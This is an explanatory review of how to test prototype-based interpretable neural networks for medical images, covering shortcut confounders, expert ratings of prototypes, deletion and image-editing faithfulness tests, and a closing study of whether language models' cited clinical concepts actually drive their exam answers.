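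Suppose, for example, that the training data contain equal numbers of people with and without a collapsed lung, and that 75% of those with a chest drain have the condition, compared with 25% of those without one. The network learns to start from these figures. One patient has no drain, but the appearance of the lung doubles the odds of a collapse, so the score rises from 25% to 40%. Another has a drain, but the lung looks healthy, which halves the odds and lowers the score from 75% to 60%. The network therefore ranks the patient with the healthy-looking lung as more likely to have a collapse. If both patients had started from the overall rate of 50%, their scores would be 67% and 33%, and the network would rank them correctly.

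Kina and Petersen conclude that the encoder's output still contained the diagnostic features, and that the error came mainly from how the last part of the network used them. This makes an unchanged encoder less worrying. But their test set had only 100 images, and the method works only if someone knows whether each new patient has a drain. For a prototype network, it would also be an incomplete fix, because it corrects the final answer but not the similarity scores, so a clinician would still see the same misleading match.

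Nauta and colleagues tested the corrected version of PIP-Net's skin network on malignant images with coloured patches pasted in. The small remaining drop of 3.6 points is good evidence that the other prototypes hardly responded to the patches, whatever the encoder had learned. The result doesn't rule out other confounders in the photographs. They report no comparable test of whether the hip network's remaining prototypes still responded to the emergency view.

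Removing prototypes can also lower accuracy. Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, trained a ProtoPNet on bird photographs after adding coloured squares to half of the species, and asked 31 people without special training to remove the prototypes that focused on the squares. They removed about 81 each on average. Setting those prototypes' weights to zero lowered accuracy by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers' method, which readjusts the remaining weights while keeping the encoder and prototypes fixed, lowered it by only 0.5 points.

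Donnelly and colleagues also applied this method to a skin lesion network with 21 prototypes. They identified ten that either missed the lesion or duplicated another prototype. Removing nine of them raised accuracy from 70.4% to 71.0%. The method flagged the tenth as too important to remove, and when they removed it anyway, along with the other nine, accuracy fell to 57.9%. This prototype seemed to show a confounder, so the network may have depended heavily on a shortcut. Alternatively, the prototype may have captured something useful about the lesion that the patch didn't show. The drop in accuracy doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because removing either a strong shortcut or a strong clinical sign would lower accuracy substantially.

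Readjusting the weights can also make a model rely more on another confounder. In one of Donnelly and colleagues' examples, removing a prototype roughly doubled the weight of another, fairly different one. This is harmless if the second prototype represents a real sign. But the shortcut benchmark notes, citing DeGrave and colleagues, that networks may have several redundant shortcuts and can use another when one is blocked. For example, if PIP-Net's hip network were retrained without its 20 emergency-view prototypes, it might give more weight to the prototype that seems to show worn bone. The new explanations would contain no bed frames and would look more medical, even if the network had only switched from using immobility as a shortcut to using age.

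## What does expert review of prototypes find, and what can it miss?

To judge whether prototypes make medical sense, developers usually ask clinicians to rate the prototypes or their matches with new cases. These ratings measure how plausible the prototypes look, not how faithfully they reflect the way the model makes its predictions. For example, a network can switch from one shortcut to another and end up with prototypes that look more medical than before.

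Some papers report the result of expert review in a single sentence. *Interpretable and Steerable Sequence Learning via Prototypes* states that two independent cardiologists verified its claim that the model had learned meaningful heartbeat patterns. More recent papers publish ratings, which vary widely.

### Two reviews of breast prototypes

In *On the Applicability of Prototypical Part Learning in Medical Images*, Carloni, Berti and colleagues trained a ProtoPNet to tell benign from malignant breast masses, using 1,056 mammogram images already cropped to the mass. An automatic check removed some of the prototypes, leaving 11 benign and 18 malignant ones. A radiologist with 16 years of experience then rated how specific these were to their class on a scale from 1 to 5. She found about 88% of the malignant prototypes acceptable, but only 50% of the benign ones.

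The radiologist also looked at 30 test images, each next to its best-matching prototype, and judged 20 of the matches clinically similar. Finally, she rated whole explanations, each made up of the two best-matching prototypes, and found them convincing for 89% of the masses that the network classified as malignant and 50% of those it classified as benign.

Carloni and colleagues suggest that the difference reflects how radiologists work. A suspicious outline is easy to spot, and seeing it in one view is enough to call the patient back. To decide that a mass is benign, a radiologist has to examine it in two views and rule out overlapping tissue. The network received one cropped image at a time, so it couldn't do this.

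That explanation does not seem to hold for all breast networks. *An explainable-by-design end-to-end AI framework based on prototypical part learning* (Berti, Scapicchio and colleagues, 2025) found that malignant prototypes looked worse than non-malignant ones. The researchers trained ProtoPNet on breast tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays from several angles into a stack of slices. Two radiologists used a scale of 1 to 5 to score five prototypes from each class and 22 matches, and a score of 3 or more counted as acceptable.

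| Review | Benign prototypes accepted | Malignant prototypes accepted | Matches accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, one radiologist | 50% | about 88% | 20 of 30 |
| Tomosynthesis, first radiologist | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 14 of 22 |
| Tomosynthesis, second radiologist | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 10 of 22 |

The reversal may be partly chance. The first radiologist accepted nearly as many malignant prototypes as benign ones, although the malignant ones scored lower on average (2.2 compared with 3.2). The second accepted four of the ten prototypes, all benign, but four chosen at random would all fall in the same class about 5% of the time. The networks also learned from different data. The tomosynthesis data came from only 101 patients and included distorted tissue as well as masses, and Berti and colleagues blame the poor ratings mainly on the data. Neither review is large enough to show which class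 a prototype network tends to represent better.

The tomosynthesis paper credits two of its authors with "validation". If these were the two radiologists, they weren't independent reviewers, but their ratings were so unfavourable that bias in the model's favour seems unlikely. When they saw the full explanations for 22 lesions, one trusted the classification in 13 cases and the other in 7.

One reviewer said that parts of the explanations didn't fit the signs radiologists are taught, and that the computer "probably reads in a different grayscale". That may be true, but the mismatch could also mean that the network relied on a shortcut. A reviewer who assumes that the network detects something people can't see may excuse the prototypes that most need checking.

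A summary can also be more favorable than the review it describes. In the doctoral thesis *Human-Aligned Deep Learning*, which includes the mammogram work, Carloni (2025) concludes that the explanations are "aligned with a radiologist's viewpoint". The evidence is a review by one radiologist, who rejected half of the benign prototypes and a third of the matches.

### A "normal" prototype with a sign of dementia

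De Santi, Schlötterer and colleagues (2024) report a more favourable review in *PIPNet3D*. They adapted PIP-Net to three-dimensional brain scans and trained five networks, on different portions of the data, to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from people with normal cognition. The networks produced 35 prototypes in total, and two radiologists from a hospital in Marburg rated each one from 1 to 6.

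The radiologists judged that 70% of the prototypes were in a brain region that Alzheimer's typically affects, that 90% showed a pattern that fitted the diagnosis the prototype supports, and that the network's classification was right for 90%. Their scores agreed well, with an intraclass correlation (roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between prototypes) between 0.76 and 0.85 for the three questions.

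However, the standard for acceptance was lenient. A prototype passed if its average score was at least 3.5, the midpoint of the scale, so it could pass with a 2 from one radiologist and a 5 from the other. A prototype that counts towards "normal" also fitted its diagnosis as long as it showed nothing abnormal, which is true of almost any piece of healthy brain. The radiologists accepted the pattern in 93% of the "normal" prototypes but considered only 54% to be in a relevant region.

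The written comments were more informative than the scores. De Santi and colleagues asked the radiologists which signs in each region supported or weighed against each diagnosis. For one prototype that counted towards "normal", both radiologists noted dilated ventricles. These fluid-filled spaces enlarge as the brain shrinks, and the radiologists considered their dilation a sign of Alzheimer's. So the network apparently counted a sign of the disease as evidence of health. Two prototypes that counted towards Alzheimer's showed little or no sign of it.

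The researchers then switched off the prototypes whose pattern didn't fit. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy for patients and for healthy people, stayed at 82%. This suggests that the networks' accuracy didn't depend on those prototypes, but it doesn't show that the radiologists were right about them. Removing a sound prototype can also leave accuracy unchanged if another one provides the same information.

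### More convincing prototypes, less accurate network

Song and colleagues tested more carefully whether the prototypes that ProtoSSL learns from unlabelled ECGs make sense to people. They compared ProtoSSL with a network that had learned its prototypes from labels. The raters were seven final-year medical students from one US school, all trained to read ECGs. The students didn't know which network had produced which prototype, and the order of the two networks varied at random from case to case.

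The students rated explanations for 20 ECGs, five for each of four diagnoses: a heart attack affecting the front of the heart, a block in the left branch of the heart's wiring, a block in the right branch, and an extra beat that starts in the lower chambers. For each network, they answered yes or no to whether the prototype was a good example of the diagnosis and whether it convincingly matched the patient's ECG. They also said which network did better. The yes-or-no answers matter because, as Davoodi and colleagues point out, a preference between two prototypes doesn't show that either is any good.

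The students accepted 91.4% of ProtoSSL's prototypes and 66.4% of the label-trained network's. They accepted 82.9% of ProtoSSL's matches and 67.9% of the label-trained network's. All seven students accepted more from ProtoSSL on both questions. Yet the label-trained network classified better, with an average AUC of 0.900 over the dataset's 71 diagnoses, compared with 0.881 for ProtoSSL.

A network's accuracy and how sensible its prototypes look are therefore poor guides to each other. Song and colleagues suggest that training on labels favours whatever separates one diagnosis from another, even if it comes from an unusual or faint example. Learning from unlabelled data may instead favour patterns that are common and therefore easy to recognise.

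For a heart attack, for example, both networks chose a prototype with the expected sign, a raised segment just after the main spike of the heartbeat, but the sign was clearer in ProtoSSL's. All seven students accepted ProtoSSL's prototype, and five accepted the label-trained network's. The lower rating doesn't mean the label-trained network had learned the wrong sign. A faint example might even be more useful for telling the diagnosis from similar ones, much as experienced teaching doctors remember borderline cases as well as typical ones.

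It is less certain that the labels caused the difference. ProtoSSL learned its prototypes from a separate, large collection of ECGs, so it may have found clearer examples because it had more data. The AUCs also cover all 71 diagnoses, so the label-trained network may not have been more accurate on the four that the students rated.

Accuracy and plausibility can also improve together. Among the five Alzheimer's networks, those whose prototypes kept more closely to a single brain region tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.89. Five networks are too few to establish a rule, and this property was computed from a brain atlas rather than judged by experts. But both studies suggest that developers need to measure accuracy and plausibility separately.

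The students also disagreed with each other fairly often. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.29, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 means perfect agreement. They answered yes to about 77% of the questions. If they had answered at random at that rate, any two of them would have agreed about 65% of the time (0.77² + 0.23² ≈ 0.65). A kappa of 0.29 implies that they agreed about 75% of the time. So there can be a good deal of doubt about particular prototypes even when the acceptance rate is 91.4%.

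### Comparing prototypes with annotations

Expert time is expensive, so some researchers instead compare prototypes with annotations that experts have already made. *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models* proposes a set of measures for this, the Prototype Evaluation Framework for Coherence (PEF-Coh). The researchers applied it to a public collection of mammograms in which experts had marked each abnormality and described it in standard terms.

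For every prototype with a nonzero weight, the PEF-Coh framework takes the ten best-matching training patches. The prototype counts as relevant if at least one of the ten contains the centre of a marked abnormality. Its purity is the share of the ten patches that show the most common category among them, such as mass or calcification (a deposit of calcium).

Coverage is the share of the 132 detailed categories in the data, such as an oval mass with a sharp margin, that at least one prototype represents. Class match is the share of relevant prototypes that give most weight to the diagnosis more common in their category.

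PEF-Coh also measures whether a network finds the abnormality in new images, using intersection over union (IoU). IoU is the area where two regions overlap, divided by the total area they cover together. It is 1 if the regions coincide and 0 if they don't overlap. Two squares of the same size, one shifted sideways by 60% of its width, overlap by 0.4 of a square and together cover 1.6 squares, so their IoU is 0.25.

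The researchers tested ProtoPNet, PIP-Net and BRAIxProtoPNet++, a version of ProtoPNet for mammograms that takes each prototype from a different image. The table shows averages over three training runs.

| Measure | ProtoPNet | BRAIxProtoPNet++ | PIP-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes in use | 400 | 400 | 90 |
| Relevant prototypes | 36% | 30% | 28% |
| Purity (mass or calcification) | 37% | 22% | 31% |
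| Coverage | 12% | 25% | 10% |
| Class match | 52% | 61% | 65% |
| IoU, strongest prototype | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| IoU, ten strongest prototypes | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.13 |

About two thirds of the prototypes failed the relevance test, even though one patch in ten was enough to pass. Among those that passed, fewer than four patches in ten typically showed the same type of abnormality. The class match is also less impressive than it looks, because with only two diagnoses, random weights would match about half the time.

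The researchers also displayed the ten best patches for a selection of prototypes that looked reasonable. The patches of a single prototype still often looked different from each other. For one prototype, most patches showed irregular masses with spiculated margins, but some showed calcifications. Several prototypes in one network all represented the chest muscle at the edge of the image, and others represented the black background.

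Carloni and colleagues cropped their images to the mass before training, so their prototypes could hardly land on chest muscle or black background. Cropping therefore makes it easier for a prototype to look relevant. This may explain why their radiologist accepted 88% of malignant prototypes, which otherwise seems hard to reconcile with these results from the same public image collection.

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Prototype Networks for Medical Image Analysis* (2025) compared prototypes with boxes that physicians drew on mammograms and images of bowel polyps. The mean IoU was 0.25 ± 0.29. Since IoU can't be negative, a spread this large suggests that many prototypes barely overlapped with the physicians' boxes while others matched them well.

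IoU can be low even when a network uses the right part of the image. PEF-Coh uses patches of 130 × 130 pixels. If a patch fully contains a lesion of 50 × 50 pixels, the IoU is only 2,500 / 16,900, or about 0.15. A high IoU can also mislead. It shows that the patch covers the lesion, but a prototype that responds to scanner texture inside the lesion would score just as well as one that responds to the lesion's margin.

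Annotations are most useful for finding prototypes in irrelevant parts of an image, because a computer can use them to check hundreds of prototypes by the same rule. They can't replace the radiologists who noticed dilated ventricles in a "normal" prototype.

### How a review can produce 95% agreement

The result of an expert review can depend more on how the question is worded than on the quality of the prototypes. In *CaliDent-Net*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to sort dental X-rays into four groups: cavities, fillings, implants and impacted teeth. The network compares the whole X-ray with one prototype for each group and shows similar training images as its explanation. A clinician who co-wrote the paper reviewed 40 randomly chosen retrievals and judged 38 consistent with the predicted group.

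Choosing the retrievals at random was good practice because it prevented anyone from picking the best ones. But consistency with the predicted group is easy to achieve. If the network predicts "implant" and displays another X-ray with an implant, the retrieval counts as consistent, even if the implants are of different types and in different parts of the mouth. A program that displayed any training image with the predicted label, however dissimilar, would probably score close to 100%. The 95% therefore gives almost no information about whether the network can find similar images.

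The reviewer also knew what the network had predicted and, as an author, had an interest in the result. Miao and colleagues call the review preliminary and say that stronger evidence would need independent, blinded dental readers, criteria set in advance, a measure of agreement between readers, and marked lesions for comparison. The sample is also small, so even if the judgements were sound, 38 out of 40 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 83% to 99%.

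### A sounder review

A better review would show the experts every prototype with a nonzero weight, or a random sample if the network has hundreds. Each prototype should come with several matches, including weaker ones and some from new patients. De Santi and colleagues included every prototype but illustrated each with only its best-matching training scan. A single scan can't reveal that a prototype responds to masses in some images and calcifications in others.

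The results should also account for the prototypes' weights. If experts accept nine of ten prototypes, but the tenth supplies half of the score for "fracture" in a typical patient, a 90% acceptance rate would give a false impression of how the network reaches its diagnoses.

The experts should next describe what the patches have in common and say which diagnosis that shared feature would support. They should do this before learning how the network uses the prototype, because someone who already knows that a prototype counts towards "malignant" can usually find something suspicious in it.

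Asking reviewers to describe a prototype in their own words is a demanding test. *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers* (2023) describes research on visual concepts that a network had learned. Participants were right 97% to 99% of the time when they had to spot an image that didn't belong with the others, but only 56% gave the most common word or a synonym when they had to name a concept in one word. People can evidently see that images belong together without agreeing on what they show, so a prototype may look coherent without having a clear medical meaning.

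The researchers should also mix in material that contains no diagnostic knowledge, without telling the experts. Random patches from the same part of the body would show how often experts accept a patch just because it shows anatomy. Prototypes from a network trained on shuffled labels are a stricter comparison, because that network has the same design and was trained on the same images.

Suppose experts accept 80% of the real prototypes and 60% of those from the shuffled-label network. Suppose also that they accept 95% of the real prototypes that show a diagnostic sign and 60% of the rest, the same rate as for the shuffled-label network. If p is the share of real prototypes that show a sign, then 0.95p + 0.6(1 − p) = 0.8, so p ≈ 0.57. An 80% acceptance rate would then mean that only about 57% of the real prototypes show a diagnostic sign. None of the reviews described here included such a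 comparison, so nobody knows how far to adjust their acceptance rates.

Several experts should rate the material independently, and at least some of them should have no connection to the developers. The researchers should report how much the experts agree, corrected for chance. The choice of experts also matters. Song and colleagues note that final-year students may prefer clear textbook examples and more experienced clinicians might rate the same prototypes differently.

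The reviewed cases should include some that the network got wrong. Song and colleagues used only ECGs that both networks had classified correctly. This made the comparison fairer, but they acknowledge that it may overestimate how good the explanations would look in practice. The two breast reviews used random test cases from networks that were right about 70% of the time, so some explanations probably supported a wrong diagnosis. This could be one reason their ratings were lower.

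Studies should report expert ratings of prototype matches separately for right and wrong predictions. If experts find the matches equally convincing in both groups, how convincing a match looks won't help a doctor spot the network's mistakes.

Finally, the experts should record why they reject a prototype, because a score of 2 out of 5 doesn't identify the problem. The prototype may show background, mix unrelated findings, show a real sign but support the wrong diagnosis, or show nothing the expert recognises. Developers would respond differently to each. For example, they might crop the images to remove background, but a sign that supports the wrong diagnosis could mean that the training data is mislabelled.

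### What the experts can't see

Even a review that did all this could miss a confounder that people can't see. In the invented mammography network that responds to scanner texture, an expert would describe the masses accurately and accept the prototypes. Adding more experts wouldn't help, because they couldn't see the texture either. High agreement shows that the experts judge the patches the same way, but they can all be wrong about the network for the same reason.

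The shuffled-label comparison wouldn't expose this confounder either. Shuffling removes the link between the scanner and the diagnosis, so only training on the real labels would encourage a network to favour the texture. Because most of the malignant masses came from that scanner, the real network's prototypes might look more convincing than the shuffled ones, and the researchers could mistake the effect of the confounder for medical knowledge.

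Experts can also reject a valid prototype. De Santi and colleagues point out that the Alzheimer's prototypes with few visible signs of disease may reflect either faulty reasoning or undiscovered patterns that people may not be able to see. One reason to apply neural networks to brain scans is to discover such patterns, which developers can't do if they remove everything that experts don't recognise.

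Removing the rejected prototypes from the Alzheimer's networks made no clear difference to accuracy, so little seems to have been lost. But accuracy dropped sharply in Donnelly and colleagues' skin lesion network, so it makes sense to investigate a prototype that experts don't recognise before removing it.

Expert review also can't establish which feature of a marked region a prototype responds to. De Santi and colleagues took the dilated ventricles as a hint that the network was reasoning incorrectly, and it may have been. But the marked region also contained other tissue, and the prototype could have been responding to something healthy there, in a person whose ventricles happened to be large. The radiologists' description of the scan would be correct in either case. To find out, someone would have to change the ventricles in the image and see whether the similarity score changes.

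## Which tests show what a prototype responds to and whether it drives the diagnosis?

A prototype explanation relies on several links between the image and the diagnosis, and changing the ventricles in a brain scan would test only one of them. A network can pass a test of one link and fail a test of another, so Le and colleagues recommend testing the links separately, at five levels.

| Level | Test | Question |
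|---|---|---|
| 1. Branch to prediction | Turn off the part of the network that uses prototypes | Does the prediction depend on the prototypes at all? |
| 2. Region to prototype | Remove the highlighted region from the image | Does the prototype's similarity score fall? |
| 3. Prototype to prediction | Remove the prototype | Does the prediction change? |
| 4. Prototype to clinical concept | Have experts rate the prototype or compare it with their annotations | Does it show something clinically meaningful? |
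| 5. Explanation to clinician | Give clinicians predictions with and without explanations | Do they decide better with the explanations? |

The branch test applies only to networks with a second branch that bypasses the prototypes. ProtoPNet and PIP-Net have no such branch, so their testing can start with the region test. The region and prototype tests assess faithfulness, expert review assesses clinical meaning, and the last level assesses usefulness.

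Passing at one level doesn't imply passing at another. In the invented ankle example, one prototype might have represented a letter in the corner of the film, but it had no weight for either answer, so blanking out the letter would lower the prototype's score without changing the diagnosis. In the skin lesion study, pasting in coloured patches and disabling the prototypes for them showed that these prototypes did drive diagnoses, but the patches mean nothing clinically. A prototype that correctly picks out a fracture line may not help a surgeon who has already seen the fracture.

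Few researchers have run these tests. Of the 101 papers that Le and colleagues analysed in detail, 26 offer explicit explanations, 20 by showing parts of images and six by showing whole cases. Only four of the 26 test whether the explanations are faithful. One checks the link from region to prototype and three check the link from prototype to prediction, so none checks both. Most of the remaining papers show a few hand-picked images, check whether heatmaps overlap lesions that experts marked, or score the prototypes themselves. Only one, on estimating fetal age from ultrasound, compares clinicians' decisions with and without explanations.

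The 101 papers include image classification studies only if they changed the prototype design. Papers that applied an existing design to a new organ or dataset are among the survey's other 385 studies, and some of those may contain further tests.

### One prototype, two tests

The invented mammography network shows why both faithfulness tests are needed. It gave a new mass a 0.89 probability of malignancy, based on a similarity of 1.79 to the malignant prototype and 0.41 to the benign one.

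Setting the malignant prototype's similarity to zero removes its contribution. The malignant total becomes −0.20, which comes entirely from the benign prototype's negative weight, and the benign total becomes 0.41. The malignancy probability falls from 0.89 to 0.35. The network's answer changes from malignant to benign, so the malignant prototype does drive the diagnosis.

Calculating this result doesn't require running the network again, but the size of the drop depends on what replaces the score. A similarity of exactly zero would require an infinite distance, which no real mammogram has. If the replacement were 0.41, as for a mass that resembles the two prototypes equally, the probability would fall only to 0.50.

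Now suppose a researcher restores the prototype, blanks out the displayed region and runs the network on the altered image. Most of the match remains, even without the region that was supposed to explain it. The d² between the malignant prototype and its closest patch rises from 0.2 to 0.3, so the similarity falls only from 1.79 to 1.47. If the benign match stays the same, the malignancy probability is still 0.83.

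The match could survive because the patch vector depends on something outside the box, such as scanner texture that covers the whole image. Or, since ProtoPNet keeps only the best match, the network may have found a good match elsewhere, perhaps in a second mass. The researcher can tell these apart by checking the score at the original position. If that position still scores 1.47 with its contents gone, the mass in the box contributed little to the match.

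Removing the prototype showed that it mattered to the diagnosis in this example. The mass in the box mattered little, though a radiologist who knew only the removal result might naturally conclude otherwise.

### What researchers have removed so far

By the survey's count, Gautam, Höhne and colleagues (2022) published the only test of the link from image region to prototype, in *Demonstrating The Risk of Imbalanced Datasets in Chest X-ray Image-based Diagnostics*. They trained ProtoPNets to detect pneumonia, then took the half of each image's pixels that a prototype's heatmap marked as least important and replaced them with random values. If the heatmap is right, the similarity score should hardly change.

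In a network trained on equal shares of pneumonia images from two hospital systems, the score fell by an average of 53%. With a sharper heatmap, which traces the score back through the network's layers, the average drop was still 48%. Gautam and colleagues left the highlighted pixels in place, so their test shows whether the rest of the image matters, but not whether the prototype depends on the highlighted region.

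They repeated the test on two networks trained on images in which all the pneumonia cases came from one hospital system and all the others from a second. The score fell by only 12–13%. These networks had learned to tell the hospitals apart, largely from text printed on the X-rays. By this measure, the heatmaps were most faithful in networks that had apparently learned nothing about pneumonia. This may be because printed text is easier for a heatmap to isolate than a hazy area of lung.

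Another test removes the most important parts of an image first. In *MProtoNet*, Wei, Tam and Tang (2023) trained networks on brain scans from 369 patients to distinguish high-grade from low-grade tumours. They set the voxels (three-dimensional pixels) with the highest heatmap values to zero, then the next highest, and plotted how quickly classification got worse, which gives a deletion curve. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) also uses the reverse, an insertion curve, made by restoring pixels to a noise image as Carmichael and colleagues did with bird photographs.

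Wei and colleagues summarise the curve by the area under it, scaled so that a steady decline would score 0.5 and an immediate collapse would score close to 0. Their own prototype network scored 0.079 and ProtoPNet scored 0.609, although the two were about equally accurate. An ordinary network with a standard heatmap method scored 0.112, better than the 0.170 of XProtoNet, another prototype network. Prototypes therefore don't guarantee a more faithful heatmap. The test also doesn't assess individual prototypes, because each heatmap averages all the prototypes of the correct class.

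Djoumessi and colleagues came closer to testing individual prototypes. In their drusen network, each prototype covers a 33 × 33 pixel patch. The matched patches, five for each of ten prototypes, cover at most 22% of a retinal scan. When the researchers hid the rest of the scan, the AUC barely changed (0.9918 compared with 0.9916). This mostly confirms that the design works as intended, since a patch vector in this network can't depend on pixels outside its patch.

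In a more informative test, the researchers started from these mostly hidden scans and also hid the five patches that best matched a particular prototype. The predicted probability of drusen fell by an average of 0.42 for disease prototypes on scans with drusen, and rose by an average of 0.27 for healthy prototypes on healthy scans. So the matched patches affect the prediction in the expected direction. But the drop can't be credited to one prototype with certainty, because the patches that match one disease prototype may also match others, and the researchers report changes in the prediction but not in each similarity score.

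Hiding a patch removes the druse along with the normal retina and scanner texture around it, so the drop doesn't show which of the three the prototype responded to.

### Editing the sign and leaving the rest alone

A more specific test changes the diagnostic sign and holds everything else fixed. Suppose a researcher makes four versions of the invented mammogram, combining a spiculated or smooth margin with texture from the original scanner or a different one. For simplicity, the similarity to the benign prototype stays at 0.41 in all four.

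| Margin | Scanner texture | Similarity to malignant prototype | Malignancy probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiculated | Original | 1.79 | 0.89 |
| Smooth | Original | 1.60 | 0.86 |
| Spiculated | Different | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Smooth | Different | 0.50 | 0.54 |

Changing the texture shifts the prototype's score a great deal, while smoothing the margin barely shifts it, whichever scanner the texture comes from. A researcher who edited only the margin would learn that it has little effect, but not what the prototype responds to instead. If the prototype did respond to the margin, smoothing it would shift the score much more than changing the texture would. The researcher could then make the margin spikier in small steps to see whether the score changes with the severity of the sign.

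Such edits are difficult to make. Image-generating software can now add or remove a finding on a chest X-ray, but *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing* (2026) warns that an edited image can show the requested change and still alter another finding or move a support device. If a program removed the signs of a collapsed lung and also erased part of the chest drain, nobody could tell which change had lowered the similarity score. A program can also preserve so much of the original image that it fails to make the edit.

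The method in that paper uses a mask to combine the edited picture with the original, which helps confine the change to one area. Other features inside that area can still change, such as the density of a mass whose margin is being smoothed. Before researchers use edited images to test a network, people who don't know what was edited need to check that only the intended sign has changed.

Researchers can also build test images whose contents they already know. *FunnyNodules* (2025), a customisable dataset of such images for testing explanations, suits networks in which each prototype represents one value of an attribute, such as the degree of spiculation. Researchers can count how often the network selects a prototype whose value is within one step of the true one and, separately, how often the selected prototypes lead to the right diagnosis. Because the true values are known, no expert has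 to judge whether the match looks reasonable. But a network that passes these tests still needs testing on images from real patients.

### Pairs of patients and planted confounders

Researchers can also look for real images that differ in the sign and little else. They might pair a spiculated mass with a smooth one of similar size and density, imaged on the same make of scanner in patients of similar age. A second set would pair masses with similar margins imaged on different makes of scanner. If a prototype responds to the margin, its scores for the two images in a pair should differ clearly in the first set and be similar in the second.

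Images can be matched only on what the hospital recorded, and the hip X-rays showed that matching on age and sex may not be enough. Spiculated masses are also usually cancers, so most pairs would differ in diagnosis as well as in margin, and the prototype might respond to some other feature of cancer. Pairs of benign masses, such as a spiculated surgical scar and a smooth cyst, would help.

Where natural pairs are scarce, researchers can add a confounder to the images, so they know exactly which shortcut was available to the network. Le and colleagues suggest training a network on images with an added marker, counting how often its prototypes respond to the marker, and measuring accuracy once the marker is removed.

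Gautam and colleagues ran a similar experiment with whole hospital systems. They combined two public collections of chest X-rays, one from each system, and trained 11 networks on different mixes. The share of pneumonia images that came from the first system ranged from 0% to 100%, in steps of ten percentage points. Every network was trained on equal numbers of images with and without pneumonia. They then tested each network on three sets of images. In one set, all the pneumonia images came from the first system and all the others from the second. Another set reversed this, and the third was balanced.

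The networks trained at the two extremes were detecting hospitals, since they were almost 100% accurate on the test set that followed the pattern in their training data, near 0% on the reversed set, and at chance on the balanced one. Prototypes began to respond to the printed text at a split of only 60 to 40. The network trained on an even split was the most accurate on the balanced set, but reached only 63.9%. On an easier task, telling abnormal X-rays from normal ones, the networks relied less on the hospital and the best accuracy was 73.0%.

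Balancing the hospitals removed only one kind of confounder. The network trained on an even split still had a "no pneumonia" prototype that responded to chest tubes. Le and colleagues point out that planting a confounder can show whether a network relies on it, but not whether the explanations are faithful in general or useful to clinicians.

Data from a hospital the network has never seen can work like a reversed test set if the confounder is related to the disease differently there. Comparing the prototypes' scores is more informative than comparing accuracy alone. Suppose radiologists at both hospitals grade the same number of masses as heavily spiculated, but those at the new hospital score much lower on the malignant prototype. Something other than spiculation must be affecting the scores, and researchers can look for it even if accuracy has hardly changed.

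### Are edited images a fair test?

The mammography network was never trained on images of a mass covered by a blank square. It may react to the square's sharp edges or to the unfamiliar image as a whole, so a drop in the similarity score doesn't necessarily mean that the prototype used the covered area. *Beyond Local Inspection* (Gumpfer, Guckert and colleagues, 2026), a study of explanations for ECGs, excluded methods that alter the input because of this kind of distortion. The same problem could explain part of the 53% drop that Gautam and colleagues found, since real X-rays are not half random noise.

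The objection can explain a drop in the score more easily than a score that stayed high. In the invented example, the similarity was still 1.47 after the region was removed. For the image's strangeness to produce that result, it would have to raise the score by about as much as losing the mass lowered it.

When a score does fall, the researcher can help check the cause by blanking out an area of the same size elsewhere in the breast. If the score falls just as far, the blank square itself probably caused the drop. Djoumessi and colleagues' experiment includes a control of this kind. Hiding at least 78% of each scan made almost no difference, so the hiding itself evidently did little harm, and the later drop of 0.42 must come mainly from losing the matched patches.

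It also helps to test both adding and removing a sign. Adding spicules to a smooth mass should raise the score of a prototype that responds to them, while a clumsy edit would more likely lower the score whether it added or removed spicules. Replacing the removed sign with several fillings in turn, such as grey, blur and healthy tissue, guards against mistaking the effect of one filling for the effect of the missing sign.

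Developers could instead train the network on partly covered images, as Sacha and colleagues did, so that its training data includes covered regions. But the test then applies to the retrained network, which may work differently from the original. Comparing matched pairs of real patients avoids the objection, although it holds less constant than a good edit does. Editing and matching have different weaknesses, so if a prototype responds to the margin in both tests, the result is unlikely to be an artifact of either method.

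### Heatmaps and written explanations

Other kinds of explanation need the same tests. Gumpfer and colleagues examined 13 methods that produce heatmaps for ECG networks after training, using four networks that each detect one heart condition. Clinical guidelines state which part of the heartbeat a doctor should inspect for each condition, so they measured how much of each heatmap fell there, averaged over many recordings.

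In myocardial ischaemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle, doctors look at the ST segment, a low stretch just after the main spike. One heatmap method placed 4.6% of its emphasis on that segment and a variant of it placed 63.8% there, compared with 38.1% expected by chance. The network and recordings were the same, so the difference can only come from the methods. Many of the methods follow the height of the signal and therefore favour the tall spike. Nine of the 13 methods did worse than chance on at least one condition.

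A cardiologist couldn't safely conclude from the first method's heatmaps alone that the network ignored the ST segment, or from the variant's alone that it had learned the guideline. Gumpfer and colleagues state that they assessed plausibility, not faithfulness, because a method can highlight regions the network doesn't use. If all 13 methods highlighted the same region outside the guideline, the study couldn't distinguish a shortcut in the network from a bias that the methods share.

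Deletion tests are easy to run on language models because the models explain their answers in words. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) gave six models 150 US medical licensing exam questions. Each model answered a question and named five clinical concepts behind its answer. They then deleted the mention of one concept at a time and asked again, counting a concept as a real cause if the answer changed. Only 23.3% of the cited concepts met this criterion, including 19.2% of the 156 symptom concepts and 31.8% of the 170 anatomy concepts.

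One case described a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect. A model's explanation for its answer included all three findings. Deleting the small jaw and cleft palate did not change the answer, but deleting the heart defect did.

These percentages could be too low. If two findings point to the same disease, a model may use both and still give the same answer when either one is missing. Bolla and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that deleting words can make a case less coherent, which could raise the percentages.

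Random variation in the models' answers could also have inflated the figures. When the researchers asked the same question ten times, the models gave their usual answer about 88% of the time on average, so two runs of an identical question would disagree at least 12% of the time. If the deletion test used the same settings, some answers must have changed by chance, and Bolla and colleagues describe no control for this. Chance could also explain why concepts behind wrong answers passed more often (39.8%) than those behind right ones (21.2%), since wrong answers may vary more between runs and so be more likely to change whatever the researchers delete.

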